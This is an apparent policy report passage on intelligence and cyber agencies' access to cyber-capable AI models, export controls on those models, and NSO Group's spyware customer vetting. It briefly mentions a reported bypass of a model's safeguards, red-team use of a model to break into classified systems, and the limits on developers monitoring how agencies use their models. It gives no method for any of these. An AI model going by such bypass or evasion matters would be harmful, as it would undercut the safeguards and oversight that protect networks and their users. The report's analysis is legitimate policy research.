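Both processes apply regardless of the tool used to find the flaw. If NSA staff use Mythos to discover a new flaw in a commercial router, the American policy covers it. If NCSC staff discover a flaw with a model, it would count as a discovery by the British intelligence community, so GCHQ could decide to keep it secret.

The British rules treat flaws reported by outsiders differently from flaws the agencies find themselves. When the NCSC began taking reports through the platform HackerOne, it promised to keep them out of the equities process, according to SecurityWeek. It therefore matters who runs the model. If an AI company finds a flaw and reports it to the NCSC, GCHQ has promised not to consider keeping it secret. That promise does not apply if the company gives the NCSC the model and the NCSC finds the same flaw. It is less clear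 whether the promise covers flaws found by a contractor running the model for the NCSC, because the contractor is an outsider doing the agency's own research.

Both processes exclude some weaknesses. The American policy excludes misconfigurations, such as a server left open to the internet, although intruders often get in that way. The British process excludes flaws that a partner country has already considered under its own procedure and then shared. An American decision to keep a flaw could therefore apply in Britain without review by British officials.

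Private agreements can also limit what the American government discloses. The policy presumably allows for them because sellers of hacking tools want their methods kept secret. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor for a way into a locked iPhone and declined to submit it for review, explaining that it had not bought the technical details. An AI company could instead use a contract to require an agency to report what the model finds.

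The number of discoveries may cause more trouble than the exemptions. Ten departments cannot debate flaws one at a time when a model like Mythos Preview finds thousands of them. They could disclose almost everything automatically and discuss only a few exceptions. But if an agency's hackers propose those exceptions, they get first pick of everything the defenders have found.

AI should also make keeping a flaw secret harder to justify under the published criteria. When a model finds a flaw in an afternoon, other customers with the same model can probably find it too, and so can criminals once open-weight models catch up. Both governments treat likely rediscovery as a reason to disclose. A flaw that would once have stayed useful for five years may now last only months. But an agency that needs it for an operation next week may still want to delay disclosure.

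### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA's use of Mythos shows how quickly a model can move between defense and attack. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, its parent department, was then trying to cut Anthropic out of its contracts as a "supply chain risk" because the company would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other recipients were using it to scan their own systems.

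The NSA tested its own systems first and then Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Almost everyone benefits from the tests of Microsoft's software if the NSA reports the flaws it finds. But foreign ministries also run Microsoft software, so the NSA's hackers would want those same flaws.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, mentions networks in China and Iran as possible targets but says it is unclear whether the engineers are involved in active operations. TechRepublic reads the report more cautiously, as evidence that the NSA had begun to explore offensive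 use.

The New York Times later reported that the use was experimental. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Together, the reports make it likely that the NSA was using Mythos to prepare for attacks on foreign networks, but none of them establishes that it has used the model in a live intrusion.

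Even the milder version probably goes beyond Anthropic's standard rules. Unless the NSA works only on copies, it would be looking for weaknesses in a Chinese network without the owner's permission. Defense One reports that the agency has "carveouts" with Anthropic, which suggests that the company agreed to different terms. Neither side has published those terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA is testing the limits of access granted for defense or doing what its contract allows.

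A US official said Mythos was used in an authorised test of internal networks, correcting a misleading but widely repeated story about the NSA and the model. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said Rudd told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a red-team exercise. This was defensive work of the kind Project Glasswing exists for, and it gave the NSA a strong reason to want the model. If Mythos could break into American classified systems in hours, it could presumably do much the same to other countries' systems.

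### CISA's late access

Two days after Axios's story on the NSA, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have Mythos Preview. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and the Treasury was negotiating for its own access. CISA should have been the easiest American applicant to approve, because it helps protect banks and power plants from the attacks that Mythos made more likely and has no hacking unit of its own that could use the findings.

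Axios could not determine why CISA had been slower, but the agency was in poor shape to pursue the matter. It had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that agency technology leaders complained of having no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model. Meanwhile, officials were discussing whether CISA should coordinate Mythos scans for the whole federal government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

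DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA finally received full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, still without clear guidance. By July its Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also runs simulated attacks on federal agencies, was using Mythos to audit government code. Paganini, relaying a Reuters report, writes that the audits had already found many vulnerabilities. Nobody has disclosed how serious they were.

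The United States had a purely defensive agency, CISA, but the NSA got the model about two months earlier. The NSA had the experts and secure computers to start at once, while CISA was losing staff. If AI companies give priority to the applicants who can make the best use of a model, intelligence agencies will often come first, even in countries that have a separate civilian agency for defense.

### What a company can see

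Where the model runs determines what Anthropic can observe. Defense One points out that "access" for the NSA could mean using a company-controlled service, running a version inside a government environment, or getting a model for security tests of classified networks. On its own service, Anthropic can look for misuse as it does with other customers, unless the contract limits this. On a classified network with no outside connection, its monitoring cannot send alerts back to the company.

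Anthropic's engineers at the NSA may know more, but they would need security clearances, and telling uncleared colleagues about classified operations would be a crime. Some Anthropic employees could then know how the agency uses Mythos while their managers do not. The engineers' job was also to make the model useful to the NSA, which would make it awkward for them to police the agency's use of it. A foreign intelligence service would be even less likely to let an American company's staff watch its work.

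People with the right clearances check what these agencies do. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, promised that humans would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, and IPCO can inspect decisions in Britain. The NSA's reviewers and IPCO both apply national law and official rules. An operation in Tehran may comply with American surveillance law, which mainly protects Americans, but still break a contract that limits Mythos to defence.

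Anthropic's bargaining position is weaker still because the NSA also evaluates its models. An executive order of June 2026 directs the agency to run classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and developers may never learn the results, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A related directive encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers, so if Anthropic insists on strict limits, the NSA can turn to another company while continuing to evaluate Anthropic's models.

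Withdrawing access is the only form of control that has visibly worked. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, and an official explained that its red teams had been authorized to use Mythos through Glasswing, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Another person familiar with the matter said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, so even this control may have been incomplete. The government cut off some of its own analysts through its June export-control directive, not because Anthropic had caught the NSA breaking a rule.

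## US export control as a second gate

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, then lost the place in Project Glasswing that Anthropic had promised it. In export-control terms, the United States is the supplier state, meaning the government with legal power over the company that provides the model. A foreign agency needs approval from both the company and the US government, which has published far less than the companies about what it looks for.

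### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government issued a directive to suspend access. It covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

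News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before supplying the models to a foreign person anywhere. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

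Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its vetting would not have helped much, since know-your-business checks cover the organisation rather than its individual staff. A bank in Ohio may have Indian and Canadian analysts on its security team, and the order applied to them too.

The government did not publicly explain its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried because Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that weaker models on the market could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop all new releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

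A bypass of the safeguards explains the action against Fable 5 better than the action against Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using the model's hacking abilities, whereas Anthropic let Mythos 5 users have many of those abilities. The larger danger with Mythos 5 was diversion. The laws that Lutnick cited concern technology reaching an adversary's military intelligence, but the letter did not describe how that might happen.

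Allied governments sought access through diplomacy. At the G7 summit in France on 16 June, leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, diplomatic sources said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the EU took its case to both the White House and Anthropic.

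On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organisations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an American power company on the list, but not at ANSSI, the French cyber agency.

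The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had restored Mythos 5 for the American organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government about other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. Anthropic formally no longer needed a licence to serve foreign partners, but it was still consulting the government first.

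### Who lost access and who kept it

| Body | After 12 June | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Lost its promised place in Glasswing | Received Mythos 5 in September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fell under the order, like any foreign body | Was testing Mythos 5 by late July |
| Other foreign Glasswing partners | Lost Mythos 5 if they had it | Waited for talks between Anthropic and the government |
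| American operators of critical infrastructure | Lost Mythos 5 | Those on the government's list could have it back from 26 June |
| Cisco and Dragos, two American companies | Kept the older Mythos Preview | No reported change |

Cisco and Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The article notes that access followed nationality rather than merit, since American security firms kept it while a European defensive agency lost it. It adds that Anthropic seemed to be deciding for itself who kept the preview.

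Anthropic had said that the order did not affect its other models, so it might have been able to offer ENISA the preview instead. But one passage of Lutnick's letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the preview. A company facing criminal penalties has good reason to read that phrase broadly. An unclear order can therefore deny a foreign agency more access than the government intended.

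The EU still had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in early July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Having a second supplier helped because Commerce had written only to Anthropic, but it would have helped much less against an order covering every American developer.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place.

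All the published conditions concern Anthropic's safeguards and its relations with Washington, so ENISA could not have met any of them by giving better answers about its staff, its networks or how it handles flaws. A government that can lose a model for reasons unrelated to its own conduct also has less reason to accept conditions in return for access. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that when national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July, delegates asked the US government to inform them earlier if it planned to take such steps again.

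### How use inside the United States can count as an export

The US controls exports of civilian technology with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS normally publishes lists of controlled items and the countries to which exporting them requires a licence. It can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now require a licence.

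Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm finds no precedent for applying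 the second provision to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled design documents to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the disclosure as an export to India because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule covers only disclosures to foreign persons, a category that excludes American citizens and permanent residents. Deemed re-exports are also covered, such as a Portuguese company showing the same documents to a Brazilian employee in Lisbon.

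A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, probably receives such a release. An ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.

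The same problem arises when the user is abroad. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill's sponsors apparently thought BIS lacked that power.

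Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay responds that people can also reverse-engineer compiled programs, though laboriously, yet the deemed export rules exclude those programs. The comparison is fair in law, although distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

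The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a theory that fits cyber-capable models better. A model's individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Instructions for building a hacking tool could qualify, and the user clearly receives them. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help build.

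On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted it a week later, which left the courts little time to settle the legal questions. Members of Congress had also questioned the directive's legal basis in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to. One department can therefore cut off an ally's cyber agency without first consulting the diplomats and military officers who work with that ally.

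Even if the legal theory behind the order was weak, that would give a foreign agency little reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite publicly disagreeing with it.

### The standing rule for hacking tools

The United States has a permanent rule for exports of hacking tools that gives far more weight to who the customer is and what they will do with the tools. It grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. An early American draft drew more than 300 public comments, many warning that it would obstruct legitimate security work, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. American officials returned to renegotiate the controls in 2016 and 2017, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed the rule with *Information Security Controls*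 (2022).

The rule covers systems and software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how the computer runs. One example is a console for controlling malware on a hundred machines. The rule also covers the technology for developing intrusion software and certain equipment for monitoring internet traffic. BIS controls these items because buyers could use them for surveillance, espionage or disrupting networks (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

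License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) lets companies export these items to most customers without applying for a licence. Its availability depends partly on whether the customer is a "government end user". The definition in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* covers any national, regional or local body that provides a governmental function or service, and anyone acting on its behalf. It includes international governmental organisations, state research institutes and some utilities and airports. A company can fall under the utility and transport provisions if a government controls 25 per cent of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. The definition excludes banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies.

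The other main factor is the customer's country. BIS sorts countries into groups according to its concerns about them, and one country can belong to several.

| Customer's country | Government end user | Other customer |
|---|---|---|
| Groups E:1 and E:2: terrorism or embargo, such as Iran | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Groups D:1 and D:5: national security or arms embargo, such as China | Licence needed | Licence needed, with exceptions including hospitals, banks and incident response |
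| Groups D:2 to D:4 only: nuclear, chemical, biological or missile concerns, such as Israel | Licence needed, with narrow exceptions | ACE applies |
| None of these groups, such as France | ACE applies | ACE applies |

ACE never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect an information system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. Commerce can still license such an export, so the rule does not ban sales to friendly intelligence services.

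France and Britain are both outside the restricted groups, so an American company could send a listed tool to ANSSI or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for testing ministries that had agreed to the test. The company could not use ACE if it had reason to know that GCHQ, the centre's parent agency, would use the tool to enter a foreign network. A British minister's warrant would not help, because the minister does not own the network. This rule is clearer than OpenAI's "proper authorization", but it is uncertain how much a company has to know. GCHQ is widely known to hack foreign networks, but that does not establish what it will do with a particular tool.

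An agency in a restricted country faces a narrower rule. The Israeli government, for example, would generally need a licence, even though Israel is a close American partner. However, the rule makes an exception for national incident-response teams in restricted countries that also belong to Group A:6, as Israel does. An American company could send such a team a listed tool for responding to an attack, reporting a vulnerability or helping to investigate the attackers, but this exception would not let it send the same tool to an Israeli military hacking unit. Barker, Rhee and Schmitt (2022) name Israel, Cyprus and Taiwan as the countries whose exceptions BIS narrowed in the final rule.

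Police and courts in these countries have a narrower exception. They may receive "digital artifacts", meaning traces of an attack such as malware left on a server, to investigate incidents at banks, insurers, medical institutions or American subsidiaries. China is not in Group A:6, so its national response team gets neither exception. A company may still exchange some technical information with that team to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, because BIS does not control technology exchanged for those purposes.

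Whether a supplier needs a licence to sell to a private firm can depend on the firm's client. A Taiwanese security company that tests a local electronics manufacturer is an ordinary customer, and ACE applies. If Taiwan's defence ministry hires the same company to work on its behalf, the company becomes a government end user and its supplier needs a licence. This definition stops a government from avoiding the rule by buying through a contractor, if the exporter learns who the contractor is working for.

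ACE distinguishes between units and purposes within one government, which the AI companies' published rules do only partly. Its weakness is that the decision depends on what the exporter knows at the time of sale. The exception does not require the exporter to check afterwards whether an incident-response team has lent the tool to a military unit.

### Whether ACE covers a hosted model

ACE probably does not apply to a model that runs on the company's servers. The exception is needed only for listed cybersecurity items, and general AI models are not on the list. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced models to the broader export-control lists, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

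Export controls are more likely to cover a specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber, because one could argue that OpenAI modified it to generate intrusion software, since exploit development is part of its purpose. BIS (2022) published guidance on penetration-testing software, but it predates models that write working exploits. Even if the argument succeeded, a customer of the hosted service would not receive the software, so under BIS's older opinions there would be no export.

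Installing the model on an agency's own computers is the arrangement most clearly open to export control, because the company would hand over the software and the weights. Governments that want to keep their prompts in their own country may still prefer it. The model's individual answers could also be subject to export control if regulators adopted Rozenshtein's theory.

ACE would almost certainly not have helped ENISA in June, because Lutnick's letter demanded an individual licence. ENISA is in Greece, which is outside the restricted groups, so an American company could have sent it a malware console for authorised tests without asking permission, yet Anthropic could not let it query Mythos 5.

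### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a foreign ministry could still query a restricted Chinese model hosted in China, but the developer would need permission to install it in the ministry's own data centre.

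China's approach is close to BIS's traditional view, which treats handing over the technology, but not answering questions, as an export. Lutnick's letter went further by restricting the answers too. China's approach is easier to enforce, because a developer knows when it installs a model abroad but often doesn't know who is behind an online account. However, it does less to keep hacking abilities from foreigners, since a user can get a working exploit just as well through an interface.

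The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The Chinese open-weight models that EU agencies have been testing should therefore stay available, but later versions might not if their developers stop publishing them. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

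### Allied access since July

Axios reported on 2 July that Commerce could withdraw access again when it saw fit, so lifting the June controls did not return the decision entirely to the companies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicted that allies would welcome the reversal but called the US approach volatile. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

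The administration was also influencing access without formal orders. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and got clearance for a broad launch in July. Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could have the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate if officials make requests that companies do not feel free to refuse. After June, a company would have reason to think that refusing might bring another letter.

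The executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary 30-day review of new models. According to Tom's Hardware, it also gave federal agencies a part in choosing the trusted partners who get a model next. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Commerce imposed such licensing under other laws ten days later.

The administration had completed the detailed framework by early August but kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies outside the process would have to guess at its contents, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Some secrecy about how the government tests models is reasonable, but the United States seems to gain little by hiding from Britain or France whether they are eligible to be trusted partners.

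On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

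ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in the same period, as the European Commission confirmed on 10 September, but not to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had already given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber and had added GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). ENISA was therefore one version behind on Anthropic's models, which matters when a new version finds flaws that the previous one missed.

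Britain's exclusion was partly official. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release, and had now dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the report and adds that the White House and the companies had not immediately commented. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra before its public release, so the request either came later or did not bind every developer equally. The reversal helps Britain evaluate models but does not promise the National Cyber Security Centre a model for defending British networks.

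Two days later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Some sharing continued, and OpenAI announced its grants to NATO and the European agencies a month later.

By early December, an allied cyber agency could often get a recent American model, but it had no published rule to rely on. The government had lifted the June directive without conceding that it lacked the power to issue one. Commerce could send either company a similar letter, and the agency might not find out until it lost access to the model.

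## Earlier vetting of recipients: NSO Group and Microsoft

Under export rules, a sale is judged largely by what the supplier knows at the time. Two companies ran into the limits of what a supplier can know years before AI companies began vetting governments. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells state agencies Pegasus, spyware that copies a phone's messages and can switch on its microphone and camera. Microsoft gives approved security firms early notice of flaws in its own software.

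### How NSO chose its customers

NSO was founded in 2010 but did not adopt a human rights policy until September 2019, or its current vetting procedure until April 2020. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) counted 60 customers in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence agencies and 11 per cent military. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) counted 56 customers in 31 countries.

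NSO's compliance staff first give the buyer's country a score from 1 to 100, using published indices of press freedom, corruption, political stability and the rule of law. They also grade the proposed deal from A to D, based on the product, the agency's mission and the length of the licence. The score and grade together determine whether the deal is rated low, moderate or elevated risk, or is ruled out. NSO does not sell to countries that score below 25, and it keeps a list of 58 countries it will not do business with.

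The staff then investigate the buyer, and for riskier deals they may commission a local legal opinion or interview the agency. NSO's general counsel sets the final risk rating, managers decide whether to sell, and a board committee can veto the sale if the risk is elevated. Riskier customers may have to accept audits or a cap on the number of phones they can infect. NSO repeats the investigation at least once a year.

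Israel's defence ministry makes its own assessment. NSO needs the ministry's permission both to market Pegasus to a government and to export it, and the buyer's government must give the ministry a signed declaration about the end use. The ministry has refused several applications. A Pegasus buyer therefore has to satisfy both the company and the supplier state, much like a foreign agency that wants a cyber-capable model today.

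On human rights grounds, NSO refused about 15 per cent of new Pegasus opportunities between May 2020 and April 2021, and about 10 per cent of new opportunities from 2021 to 2023. The later refusals made up roughly 35 per cent of the value of the deals its sales staff submitted, so the rejected deals were larger than average. NSO does not name the governments it refused or accepted, so outsiders cannot check whether it refused the right ones.

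### The contract and the controls

NSO's standard contract limits Pegasus to preventing and investigating terrorism and serious crime. The customer may not target people for their political opinions or use Pegasus against foreign officials. It must have a surveillance procedure under which an independent oversight authority approves requests in writing. It must also tell NSO about any misuse and hand over relevant documents if NSO investigates.

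These terms are more specific than OpenAI's "proper authorization" because they require a particular kind of body to approve the surveillance. But the customer's own government appoints that body, and NSO normally sees an approval only if the customer shows it.

NSO also built controls into the product. It configures each system to match the contract and the export licence, for example by limiting where the customer can use it. A blocklist removes Pegasus automatically from certain phones. An audit log that the customer cannot alter records what each operator does, including which phones they target. NSO can open the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission, although a customer that refuses to cooperate risks suspension. NSO can also shut down a customer's whole system remotely with a "kill switch", which disconnects it from infected phones.

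### What customers did with Pegasus

Much of the evidence of misuse comes from Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a research institute at the University of Toronto. Their researchers examine phones for traces of Pegasus, such as its process names and records of connections to servers they have linked to it.

In July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO published its first transparency report, a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list was one of Pegasus targets. A number's presence on the list proves little, but the signs found on the 37 phones are strong evidence that those phones were targeted.

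Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phones of at least 30 activists in Thailand in 2020 and 2021, according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. In El Salvador, somebody used Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021 against staff of the news site El Faro, more often in the days before major investigations came out (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). These attacks happened after NSO introduced its vetting procedure. Some of the contracts may have predated the procedure, but the annual reviews should have covered those too.

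A score for a whole country cannot predict what one of its agencies will do before an election. Such a score would probably not have ruled out Poland, an EU member with regular elections. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many of them may have been ordinary criminal suspects, but Citizen Lab found that Krzysztof Brejza's phone was hacked 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign.

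Forensic traces identify Pegasus more reliably than they identify the customer. Court records give the locations of 1,223 victims of the 2019 attacks on WhatsApp users, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre points out that a government can target people abroad. The records include victims in Syria, where NSO could not legally sell. NSO refused for years to name any customers. In 2025 its lawyer named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as customers in court, and said the evidence in the case identified at least eight.

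### What NSO could see, and when it acted

NSO said in 2021 that it does not operate Pegasus and has "no visibility into its usage". Sworn testimony in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp casts doubt on this. A former employee of an NSO affiliate said that customers entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. According to WhatsApp's filing, an NSO vice-president testified that the company obtained the WhatsApp accounts used for the infections and controlled the servers that planted Pegasus and delivered the stolen data to customers.

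NSO replied that only its clients operate the system and that its staff have no access to the intelligence. Both accounts could be true, because a company can run servers without reading what passes through them. In that case, NSO could not see what its customers were doing partly because it had built barriers that keep its staff out of their logs. Its customers wanted this secrecy, and many governments that use AI models probably will too.

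NSO sometimes learned who a target was. In August 2020 one of its advisers, Cherie Blair, warned a lawyer for Princess Haya, the estranged wife of Dubai's ruler, that somebody might have used Pegasus on the lawyer's and the princess's phones. A British judge later held the ruler responsible. An NSO employee testified that this was one of ten cases of abuse so severe that the company disconnected the customer, according to a Guardian article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

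An investigation that relies on the suspect's cooperation can also be inconclusive. After somebody targeted Lama Fakih, a director at Human Rights Watch, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an "existing" customer was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that a former customer could have done it, or that NSO's information could have been incomplete.

Outside complaints from whistleblowers, journalists and campaign groups prompted 11 of the 12 cases NSO investigated in 2020, and NSO cut off the customer in one case. From January 2021 to the end of 2023, it received 39 reports, opened 19 investigations, and suspended or dropped six customers, which cost it $57 million in revenue. These six were about a tenth of its customers, and NSO had judged each of them fit to use Pegasus.

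NSO Group stated in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. The true rate could be much higher, because Pegasus hides on the phone and most victims never know they have anything to report. NSO's January 2026 report may not help establish that rate, since it omits how many customers the company rejected, investigated or cut off, as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) noted in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

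### Who bore the cost

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled technology. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that licence applications face a "presumption of denial". The department had found that NSO supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers, but the listing did not penalise those governments.

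WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, after NSO used a flaw in the app's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. NSO had reverse-engineered the app, built a modified version that sent the spyware through WhatsApp's servers, and redesigned its method whenever WhatsApp blocked it. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for breaking federal and California hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million in October 2025, leaving NSO owing about $4.4 million in total. NSO had charged customers up to $6.8 million for a year's use of its WhatsApp methods.

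The judgment proves that NSO itself broke into WhatsApp's systems, and NSO's Israeli licences did not protect it from American hacking law. The judgment does not prove that any particular government abused Pegasus. In its *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to consider press reports of abuses or successes, and treated the targets as people it knew nothing about. It barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp but exempted foreign governments, which were not parties to the case.

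Israel, the supplier state, also limited what the court could learn. It seized documents from NSO's offices and imposed a gag order on the seizure, according to leaked files described in *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024).

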